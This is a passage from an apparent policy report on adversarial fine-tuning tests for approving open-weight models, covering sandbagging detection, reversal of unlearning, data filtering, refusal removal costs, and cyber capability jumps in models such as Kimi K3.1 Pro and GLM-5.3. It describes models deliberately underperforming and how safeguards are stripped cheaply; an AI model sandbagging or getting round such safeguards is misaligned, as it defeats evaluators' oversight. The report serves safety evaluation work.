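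The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from weaker ones. Talking to the models failed because a good imitation of a weaker model looks just like a weaker model. Inspecting the models' internal signals worked somewhat better but was also unreliable. But fine-tuning on just one correct demonstration of the task consistently brought the sandbagging models up to full performance.

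Fine-tuning was still a poor way to detect deception, because it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This hardly matters for an approval decision, because an attacker who can get the higher score can use the skill whether the training revealed it or taught it. The danger threshold should apply to the higher score in both cases.

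The experiments give good reason to trust fine-tuning to find hidden skills, provided testers have at least one correct example of the task or a model that sometimes succeeds by itself. A future model could defeat the method by resisting the training, which the models in these experiments were not built to do.

### Knowledge that developers try to erase

Developers normally want to avoid hiding a model's skills, but they do deliberately try to remove dangerous knowledge. Whether they succeed determines which of the three cases applies. If the model regains the knowledge after a few examples, the attempt did not remove it.

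Unlearning is the cheaper way to remove knowledge. The developer trains a finished model further so that it can no longer answer questions on a chosen subject. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods by attacking the resulting models in 11 ways. Five of the attacks used only prompts, and the other six changed the weights or the model's internal signals.

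Fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples, so 16 steps is very little training. By the reasoning above, the models still had the knowledge and had only stopped using it.

Che and colleagues also found that a model's resistance to one attack largely predicted its resistance to others. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success across models. The success of attacks that changed the model also predicted, and usually overestimated, the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had held back.

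This result is especially useful to a body that approves models, because nobody can test every jailbreak, including those not yet invented. If fine-tuning recovers at least as much as prompting does, a model that stays harmless under fine-tuning will probably stay harmless under new prompts. However, the evidence is a correlation among models that had been through unlearning, and it might be weaker for models that are safe for some other reason.

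Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and some reported success. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test, such as a different random seed or question format, could turn an apparently durable safeguard into a weak one. An attacker can easily change the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order in which the model sees the examples.

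A tester who does only a few fine-tuning runs can miss a weakness that an attacker would find. Suppose that a run breaks a safeguard one time in five, depending on the random seed. A tester who does three runs will see no break about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). An attacker who does twenty runs and keeps the best will fail only about 1% of the time. Averaging the runs, as researchers often do, also hides the most successful one, which is the run that shows worst-case capability.

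The inventor of a safeguard also has little incentive to keep looking for the setting that breaks it, because they want it to hold. The same is true of a developer whose model needs approval. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims that state exactly which attack the safeguard withstood.

### Knowledge that the model never saw

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough public test of this for language models. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text and filtered out documents related to biological threats for the others.

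The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or between 8% and 9% of the data in the main stage of training. In the final stage, the milder version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

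The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They also used a version in which the model can't compare the four options, which makes it harder to guess well. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the filtered material than before, as expected of models that never learned it.

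A requirement of ten thousand steps gives little protection when the model is this small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the whole attack needed about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is three and a half hours on one H100 chip, or about $11 at the computing price Scher and colleagues assume. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

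The researchers' better argument is that an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need experts to find or write it. The 24,453 documents used in their own attack contained only harmless stand-ins, and were one part of a project that cost its creators over $200,000. If the argument is right, the filter's protection depends almost entirely on how hard the missing documents are to replace. The researchers say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it does.

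The experiment has other limits. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, so there was little knowledge to remove or restore. They also report the average of several attacks, but Qi and colleagues' work suggests looking at the strongest one.

A more serious weakness is that an attacker can leave the weights alone and give the model the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary, because they could still read and use facts they had not learned.

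Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, worked better here. It disrupts the model's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up, and models that combined it with filtering resisted answering even when given text that contained the answer. But no defence the researchers tried withstood both attacks together, in which they fine-tuned the models and also supplied the text.

An approval test that only fine-tuned a filtered model, without giving it documents or a web browser, could therefore pass a model that a moderately organised attacker would find useful. The gpt-oss team avoided this by training and testing the model with browsing. Filtering should help most when the missing information is also hard to find elsewhere.

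### When filtering fails

OpenAI's attempt to limit gpt-oss's biology data had no detectable effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend on how developers do it, and they complain that developers seldom publish how much data they removed. They read the evidence as showing that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. Filtering does little against general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge.

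Some of the evidence about niche topics comes from models that work with DNA instead of words. Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, learned to predict genetic sequences by training on the genomes of a vast range of organisms. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be bad at working with them.

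Two groups checked in 2025 whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge that Evo 2's developers had excluded from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning quickly restored some of it. Even before fine-tuning, they could read some relevant information out of the model's internal signals with a simple statistical tool. Evo 2 had apparently inferred part of the excluded knowledge from related biology that remained in the data.

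In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of human viruses. This made the model better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It improved more than a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so the gain did not come just from extra training on viruses. On a task closer to misuse, involving a virus absent from the fine-tuning data, it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so its ability was real but weak and far short of being able to design anything.

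I don't think these results conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, though they look like the opposite. Evo 2's developers removed one branch of a subject and left its neighbours, and biologists routinely share the kind of data they removed. The language models' filter cut more widely, and the researchers judged replacement data to be expensive. The studies also measured success differently. Wei's and Black's teams asked whether fine-tuning restored anything, whereas O'Brien's team asked whether extensive fine-tuning restored most of what was missing. A filtered model can fail the first standard and pass the second, so an approving body would have to decide which one matters to it. A danger threshold corresponds more closely to the second.

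### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest public trial of data removal so far concerns hacking. Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training.

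During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general data of an intermediate training stage and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

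Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Moonshot's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) reports the scores below in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column is an inference, explained below.

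| Model | Score (%) | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without data removal | 90.5 | 19 |

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Maier calls the comparison rare and worth having, but more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests.

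Even the 9.5 points are uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, or out of a multiple of 21. If there were 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks. The standard error of that difference would be nearly 11 points, more than the difference itself. Treating the two scores as independent samples, Moonshot would need about 100 tasks to clearly distinguish a gap of this size from chance. The jump from Kimi K3 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

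An attacker might also make up the difference without fine-tuning, by making more attempts. Under the formula OpenAI used for repeated attempts at hacking exercises, the released model would need a little over four independent attempts to match the other version's three-attempt score. If the model tended to repeat its mistakes (α = 0.5), it would need about six. This treats all the tasks as equally hard, but the released model may be unable to do some of them however often it tries. Still, a safeguard is weak if an attacker can overcome it with a few extra attempts on their own computer.

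Outside tests also show how much hacking ability remained. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Kimi K3 41% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64% on its index of cybersecurity skills. On another of the company's security tests, the score rose from 58% to 95%. K3.1 Pro also beat DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on the index, where DeepSeek scored 57%, but DeepSeek scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Whether the release advanced open models' hacking ability therefore depends on the test.

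Casper and colleagues had listed hacking as an open question for data filtering because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering is also difficult because much of the skill comes from general ability at programming and long tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro had that ability and did well with the hacking material removed. The gpt-oss team had reached a similar view after finding that training on hacking exercises barely helped a model that lacked general competence.

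### What a fine-tuning test would have added

Neither Maier's account of Moonshot's announcement nor the press coverage mentions fine-tuning the released model to see whether the lost skill comes back. Moonshot was unusually well placed to try this because it had the released model, a comparable version without the removal, and the removed data. In the formula for R, the score before fine-tuning would be 81.0, and the comparable version's score of 90.5 would stand in for the true ability.

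The useful result would have been a curve showing how R rises with the amount of training and data. If a few dozen examples brought the model back to 90.5%, the removal would have been largely superficial. But if that took a large collection of expert material, the removal would have been a real obstacle to attackers, and Moonshot could have roughly estimated its size. The test may be so small that the curve would be mostly noise, in which case the company would also have needed more tasks.

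It is hard to guess what the result would have been. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security in its first training was presumably still there, unlike in the models that O'Brien's team trained from scratch. Practice material for hacking is also easier to get than data on biological weapons. But such practice had barely helped gpt-oss.

Removing refusals would probably not have mattered much. NIST, the US standards agency, published results from British and American government testers who found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. If the new model behaves the same way, anyone who downloads it can get its 81.0% score without removing refusals, and a test would have to concentrate on teaching it skills.

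A model could also score higher than 90.5%. The version that got this score had learned hacking along with everything else, and Moonshot had not tried to make it as good at hacking as possible, as an attacker would. R could therefore rise above 1, and a developer who reported only the versions with and without the removed data would have measured the safeguard's effect but not the worst case.

Kimi K3's weights were already public, and K3.1 Pro is a modification of K3. K3's worst-case capability on this test was therefore at least 90.5% for anyone with Moonshot's skills and post-training budget, even though K3 itself scored 33.3%. Moonshot has not disclosed that budget, which may be far more than the seven figures assumed for gpt-oss. An evaluator who fine-tuned K3 in July with a smaller budget could have reported a much lower score, which would have been correct for an attacker with the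 same budget, yet three months later Moonshot released a model that solved 81% of the tasks.

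## What does the test cost?

No one seems to have published the cost of an adversarial fine-tuning test. OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss test includes a seven-figure sum, but that is the computing budget Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker would have, not what OpenAI spent. An estimate has to start from prices elsewhere in the industry for computing power, specialist training tasks, human experts to compare the model with, and engineers who can run large-scale reinforcement learning. Waiting for the result also has a cost, possibly more than all the rest combined.

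### Removing refusals

The first half of the test, fine-tuning the model, is cheap. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion weights to about 1%, a result that dates from 2023. He also cites a case in which fine-tuning through a developer's own service removed a commercial model's safety behaviour for a few dollars.

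Larger models take more equipment. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that removes a model's refusals and measures its dangerous knowledge before and after. A machine with eight H100 chips can handle models of up to about 300 billion weights. At the $3 per chip-hour that Scher and colleagues assume, that machine costs $24 an hour. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers had to write separate code and use a compressed copy of the model.

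Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. The researchers altered the models either by fine-tuning them or by editing their weights directly. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while direct editing left it almost unchanged. A tester who used only fine-tuning could mistake a degraded model for a harmless one.

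Prices for the very largest models are missing. Hadley cites a case in which safeguards were removed from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, but gives no cost. He thinks a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether a leading open-weight model's safeguards can be removed, and says he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published such a test. That overlooks gpt-oss, whose developer did publish one, but he may be right about the larger models released since.

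### Raising skill

Making a model better at something costs far more, because in reinforcement learning the model has to attempt each task many times. A meaningful run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025), which summarises an interview with Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for this kind of training.

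*RL Environments*, an unsigned overview, cites two larger estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's costs, estimated that the first reinforcement learning phase of DeepSeek R1 cost about $1 million, assuming the chips worked as efficiently as they do in ordinary training. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that Meta spent over $50 million on post-training Llama 3.1, with a team of roughly 200 people. Both figures are for training general skills, so they give only a rough sense of what a test might cost.

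A second way to estimate the computing cost is to multiply the number of tasks by a cost per task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, pass on an estimate of $2,400 in computing per task. At that rate, the 264 hacking exercises in the gpt-oss test would have cost about $630,000. On its blog, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guessed $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task. A reader replied that developers probably make about 10,000 attempts per task, which would raise the cost to between $1,000 and $10,000. Across these guesses, the cost of 264 tasks ranges from about $2,600 to $2.6 million.

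The tasks also cost money. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 each, and occasionally $20,000 for a complex software engineering task. At the usual prices, a set of 264 would cost between $53,000 and $528,000. OpenAI probably paid much less because it took its hacking exercises from public competitions. Evaluators working on biological weapons would have no such supply. They would also want exclusive contracts to stop contractors from reselling the tasks, and those cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

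Evaluators also couldn't buy one set of tasks and keep using it. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, so developers look for tasks that it solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Tasks that suit today's model will often be too easy for its successor, so each new approval test would need a partly new set.

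### Experts and engineers

Evaluators need human scores to interpret a model's scores. For TroubleshootingBench, specialists wrote out more than 100 laboratory procedures, and OpenAI kept 52. The 12 experts in the comparison answered one question about each. OpenAI doesn't say what this cost. If all 12 answered every question, spent half an hour on each and charged $200 an hour (both figures are guesses), the answers would have cost about $62,000. Writing and checking the questions would add to that.

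Hacking takes longer to measure. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes use a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testing twelve experts at the same hourly rate would cost $48,000. These sums are small compared with the cost of computing, and evaluators can reuse the human scores for later models until the benchmark becomes too easy.

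Staff are a bigger expense. In a 2024 study of the cost of developing leading models, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the total to research staff and the rest to hardware and a little energy. If a fine-tuning test had the same proportions, every $1 million of computing would come with $400,000 to $1 million of staff time. The test may be harder for an outside body than these figures suggest. Wallace and colleagues' paper has only five authors, but they used a reinforcement learning system that OpenAI had already built for its own models. A government institute would have to build one or borrow the developer's.

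### A worked budget

The following budget is illustrative. Suppose that testing one dangerous domain costs $3 million: $1 million for computing, $1 million for tasks, and $1 million for staff, human baselines and security. Evaluators test three domains (biology, hacking and AI self-improvement) at two checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from partway through training and from the end. The total is

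3 × 2 × $3 million = $18 million,

or 1.8% of a training run that costs $1 billion.

One fine-tuning run per test is probably not enough, because results vary from run to run. If a single run has a one in five chance of finding the model's dangerous potential, evaluators would need 11 runs for a 90% chance of finding it. If only the computing cost repeats with each run, each test costs $13 million instead of $3 million, and the total rises to $78 million, or 7.8% of the cost of training the model.

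A $1 billion run would also cost more than any in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026. The most expensive had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI's 2024 study forecast runs above $1 billion by 2027. The original $18 million would be 4.5% of the cost of a $400 million run.

The final training run is only a small part of what a leading developer spends, though. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for 2026, and $18 million is less than 0.1% of that. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $18 million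 every four hours.

The same test would be a heavy burden on a small developer. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the average cost of training a notable model between 2022 and 2025 at about $18 million, so the test would cost as much as the final training run. The requirement would mostly spare small developers if it applied only to models at the top of the permitted range.

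For gpt-oss, too, the imagined attacker's budget was large compared with the cost of training the model. OpenAI reports in the model card that training gpt-oss took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost about $6.3 million at $3 an hour. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could spend between about a sixth of that and 1.6 times as much. The same budget would add less than 1% to the training spending on a $1 billion model. A government worried about rival states, which can spend much more, would have to pay for a much larger test.

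### Delay

Published figures for delay are only loosely related to fine-tuning. METR reports that reviewers of the gpt-oss test could propose only changes that were feasible within 14 business days. This limit applied to each proposal, so the whole test may have taken longer.

The Chinese developer Z.AI held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks in 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, and it gave selected security partners access during the hold. Neither Axios nor Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, mention any adversarial fine-tuning in that period. Some developers wait almost that long anyway. Moonshot AI scheduled Kimi K3's weights for release 11 days after the model's launch, and Maier reports that it promised K3.1 Pro's weights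 within 11 days of announcing that model.

A short delay in publishing weights costs a developer little, because it can sell access to the model through its own service in the meantime. A gate on training is more expensive because it delays use of the chips intended for the next run. If OpenAI spends $19 billion on research computing in 2026 and final runs still take a tenth of it, those runs use about $5.2 million of computing a day. Leaving that capacity idle for 20 days would cost $104 million, almost six times the worked budget. In practice, the company would use the chips for smaller experiments or for serving customers, so it would lose less.

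Evaluators can shorten the wait by starting early. OpenAI, for example, tried out its procedure on o4-mini before testing a near-final version of gpt-oss. A company would also lose less by waiting under an international halt, since its competitors would have to wait too.

The number of gates matters more than the length of each one. Small steps make it safer to approve the next model based on the last one, but every step needs its own test. Ten steps with a 20-day pause at each would add more than six months and, in the worked budget, $180 million.

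### A dangerous model and who can make it

A thorough test leaves the evaluators with a model that they have deliberately made as dangerous as they could. If someone steals it, the worst-case capability for a person with almost no money rises to whatever the evaluators achieved with millions, provided that person can find somewhere to run it. Tse and colleagues describe how this works with open-weight models, where a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result for ordinary users to download.

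Even a very large model can fit on a portable drive. Forkast reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. OpenAI did not release the weights of its fine-tuned gpt-oss. An approving body would have to either destroy such a fine-tuned model, which would prevent anyone from rechecking a disputed result, or guard it for as long as the dispute might last. The training tasks need similar protection, because an attacker could use them on a different model.

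Publishing the methods also carries some risk. Wallace and colleagues disclosed theirs only in outline and judged that the value of openness outweighed the remaining danger. Dombrowski and colleagues published their software and a set of dangerous questions, but no answers. The most direct test would give the model realistic requests for help with an attack and compare its replies with correct answers from experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and warn that releasing one could be a serious security risk. When evaluators keep their best tests secret for this reason, it is harder for outsiders to check their verdicts.

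Few outside bodies could run the test. A tester would need the model's weights, which only the developer can supply before release, and people who know how to run reinforcement learning on a model that large. It would also need a lot of hardware. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and training takes several times more.

The Kimi K3 assessment gives some idea of what two well-connected government institutes can do without all of this. They published it a week after the model's launch, before its weights were due for release, and reported no fine-tuning. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their hacking tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

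### Cheaper substitutes

One way to save money is to test a helpful-only model, which developers often make anyway, and add an allowance for what further training might achieve. Once gpt-oss had its refusals removed and browsing added, the specialised training raised its biology scores by at most 4.6 percentage points, so an allowance of five points would have been enough.

The same allowance would have been far too small for Kimi K3, whose score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33.3% to 90.5% with extra post-training, though that training may have had a far larger budget. An evaluator looking only at K3 could not have known how much it could improve. The substitute omits what the expensive half of the test measures, so evaluators can set a reasonable allowance only by running the full test on similar models.

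Another option is to test smaller models and extrapolate. Dombrowski and colleagues measured the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, in two families of models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They scored dangerous ability by multiplying a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests without safeguards, their scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. Most models with intact safeguards scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so the gap widened as models grew.

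That is good evidence that a small model's result will understate the danger of a larger one, but it is less useful for predicting by how much. Accuracy rose by between 11 and 12 points for each tenfold increase in size. Another tenfold increase would take it to about 97%, and the benchmark could measure little improvement beyond that. The researchers point out that a model might do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones they used. They also removed the models' refusals but did not train them in a dangerous skill, so their trend covers only the cheaper of the test's two parts.

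Extrapolation is riskier still for skills that small models lack completely. In the British and American assessment, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of the benchmark's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Scores of zero from smaller models would not have predicted that result. Small models are more useful for debugging methods before evaluators pay to train the large one.

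Evaluators could also reserve fine-tuning for models that come close to the danger threshold on ordinary tests. Tse and colleagues recommend something similar for open-weight releases, with lighter checks for models well below the frontier and retesting after any material change. OpenAI in effect did this when it decided not to fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement. In the worked budget, testing one domain instead of three would save $12 million. That is a small saving on a $1 billion run, but testing fewer domains would also free scarce engineers and leave fewer dangerous models to guard.

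Evaluators would have to run the ordinary tests on a helpful-only model, so that refusals did not hide its ability. Even then, the trigger for fine-tuning might come too late. If the danger threshold on Moonshot's test had been 90%, evaluators would have had to start fine-tuning at a score of 33% to discover that Kimi K3 could reach it. With a trigger that low, they would probably have to fine-tune almost every model that came up for approval.

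## What do the results show about later misuse?

OpenAI's test produced scores for gpt-oss, but an attack using the model would depend on several further steps. The model would have to do the same kind of work outside the test. Someone who wants to cause harm would have to get hold of it and use it competently, and the defences against that person would have to fail.

A rough formula shows how these steps combine. Let A be the number of people who attempt an attack with the model's help. Let q₁ be the chance that one of them produces a working attack, and q₀ the chance that the same person would have produced one without the model. Let d be the chance that defences stop a working attack, and L the average damage from one that gets through. Then

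extra harm = A × (q₁ − q₀) × (1 − d) × L.

Suppose 1,000 people try to carry out an attack, the model raises each person's chance of producing a working one from 1% to 3%, and defences stop 90% of working attacks. The model then adds two successful attacks on average. If defences stopped 95%, it would add one, with the same model and test score.

An adversarial fine-tuning test mainly helps to estimate q₁, but only indirectly, because it scores the model on test tasks rather than a person using the model. The assumed attacker budget gives some idea of A, since far more people can spend $200 on altering a model than $2 million, though one person who spends $2 million can give the altered model away. Comparing the model with others already available, as OpenAI did, helps to estimate q₀. The test provides no information about d or L.

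### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

An approving body would want to know whether people who modify a model after its release get higher scores than the developer did in its test. It could check this directly for gpt-oss by running OpenAI's benchmarks on the versions other people have made since August 2025 and comparing the results with those of OpenAI's own fine-tuned version. No one seems to have published such a comparison for gpt-oss or any other model, so it is unclear whether any later version of gpt-oss exceeds OpenAI's estimate.

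Two open-weight models from Z.ai offer indirect evidence. The company released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", it wrote in the launch post, quoted by the Italian site noze in *GLM-5.3* (2026). On its own model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai states that both models have the same base and that every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.3 therefore shows how much more dangerous GLM-5.2's base could become through later training alone, which is what a fine-tuning test tries to estimate.

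The increase was largest in exploitation, which means turning a known software flaw into an attack. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each flaw is worth up to 16 points, depending on how far the model gets towards running its own code on the target. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 earned 24.4% of the points and GLM-5.3 earned 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks, the number solved rose from 29 to 105 with a two-hour limit and from 39 to 130 with a six-hour limit. Z.ai explains its ExploitGym setup for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so those counts may not be fully comparable.

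The ability to find flaws improved much less. The score on CyberGym, which tests that skill, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, so an evaluator who followed only CyberGym would have seen a modest update.

These are the developer's own scores, but two government institutes have since checked the ExploitBench result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested the older model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute tested both models, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The table converts all the scores to percentages of the maximum.

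| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| CAISI | 21.4 | about 61 |
| Japan's institute, first attempt | 17.5 | 3.8 |
| Japan's institute, corrected | 21.0 | 52.1 |

The scores differ partly because the testers counted differently. Japan's institute gave each model one try per task, Z.ai combined the results of three tries, and CAISI kept the best of three for GLM-5.3. Excluding the Japanese institute's first attempt, all three testers found that the score more than doubled from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. On the hardest stage, where the model takes control of what the program does next, the Japanese testers counted no successes for GLM-5.2 and eight for GLM-5.3.

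In the first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored far below its predecessor because it never submitted anything to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings that control how their software handles the model's earlier reasoning, and the score rose almost fourteenfold with no change to the weights. They had looked for a fault because the low score contradicted earlier reports of the model's hacking skill. Evaluators testing a new model before release might have no such reports and could approve it based on a badly configured test.

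### Would a test of GLM-5.2 have foreseen this?

None of the official assessments of GLM-5.2 tried to find its worst-case capability. CAISI judged the model's hacking skill to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, but tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusal training in place. That probably made little difference on this benchmark, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. Nobody measured how much more skill further training could add.

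If evaluators had done so in June with the seven-figure budget assumed for gpt-oss, they would have had some advantages over OpenAI's team. GLM-5.2 earned points on 37 of the 41 tasks in the Japanese institute's first run. Because ExploitBench gives partial credit, reinforcement learning on similar tasks could have rewarded small successes from the start, unlike on the simulated networks where gpt-oss always scored zero. A budget of $1 million to $10 million would also have covered about 400 to 4,000 training tasks at the $2,400 of computing per task that Barber and Denain report, compared with the 264 exercises used for gpt-oss.

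There are two stronger reasons to think the test would have fallen short. Z.ai has not disclosed what the extra post-training cost, but it could afford far more than the imagined attacker. CAISI puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its July 2026 market value at $65 billion. GLM-5.3 also improved broadly, and its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 46.2 to 66.9. If the hacking gains came from better general programming and persistence, evaluators who trained the model only on hacking tasks would have missed much of the improvement. The gpt-oss team's experience supports this.

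It is unclear how much of the gain came from hacking practice. Z.ai calls the new capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios reported at the launch that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai expected an improvement and got a bigger one. An attacker might be able to copy the hacking practice cheaply, but redoing the general training would cost closer to what a developer spends.

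A seven-figure test of GLM-5.2 would probably have shown that the score could rise, but probably not that it could more than double in two months. The result surprised even Z.ai, which knew exactly what training it was running. Outsiders with less money would have found the increase harder to predict.

The mistake would have been as much in the choice of attacker as in the testing. As with Kimi K3, a low estimate might have been accurate for a criminal group with a few million dollars, but ordinary developers made the dangerous version while improving a commercial product, and they released it to everyone. METR's example of the biology start-up had illustrated the same risk. If a test is meant to predict what the public will be able to use, its budget has to cover what anyone who might publish an improved model could spend, including the original developer.

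A halt that restricted only larger pre-training runs would not have prevented GLM-5.3, because the model did not need a larger run. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also limits post-training, but without figures from Z.ai, we cannot tell whether GLM-5.3 would have broken that limit.

### How quickly a result ages

The same budget buys an attacker more training each year, so a score can become too low even if the published weights never change. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, notes that Z.ai reported a 2.3-fold speedup in its reinforcement learning for GLM-5.3. If attackers could match that, $1 million would buy as much reinforcement learning as $2.3 million did before. The training framework is open source, though Z.ai may not have published every improvement.

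Better software around a model can matter even more. The Japanese institute found that three settings turned one of the worst scores into the best. Newer models can also be used to improve older ones, by writing worked examples to train them on or by doing the parts of a job that the older model does badly. An approval test cannot include these newer models because they do not exist yet.

The result can also lose relevance, because attackers will switch to a better open model once one is available. How soon this happens depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the gap in hacking skill at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models the institute tested in 2025.

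The two ends of that range come from different kinds of tests. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

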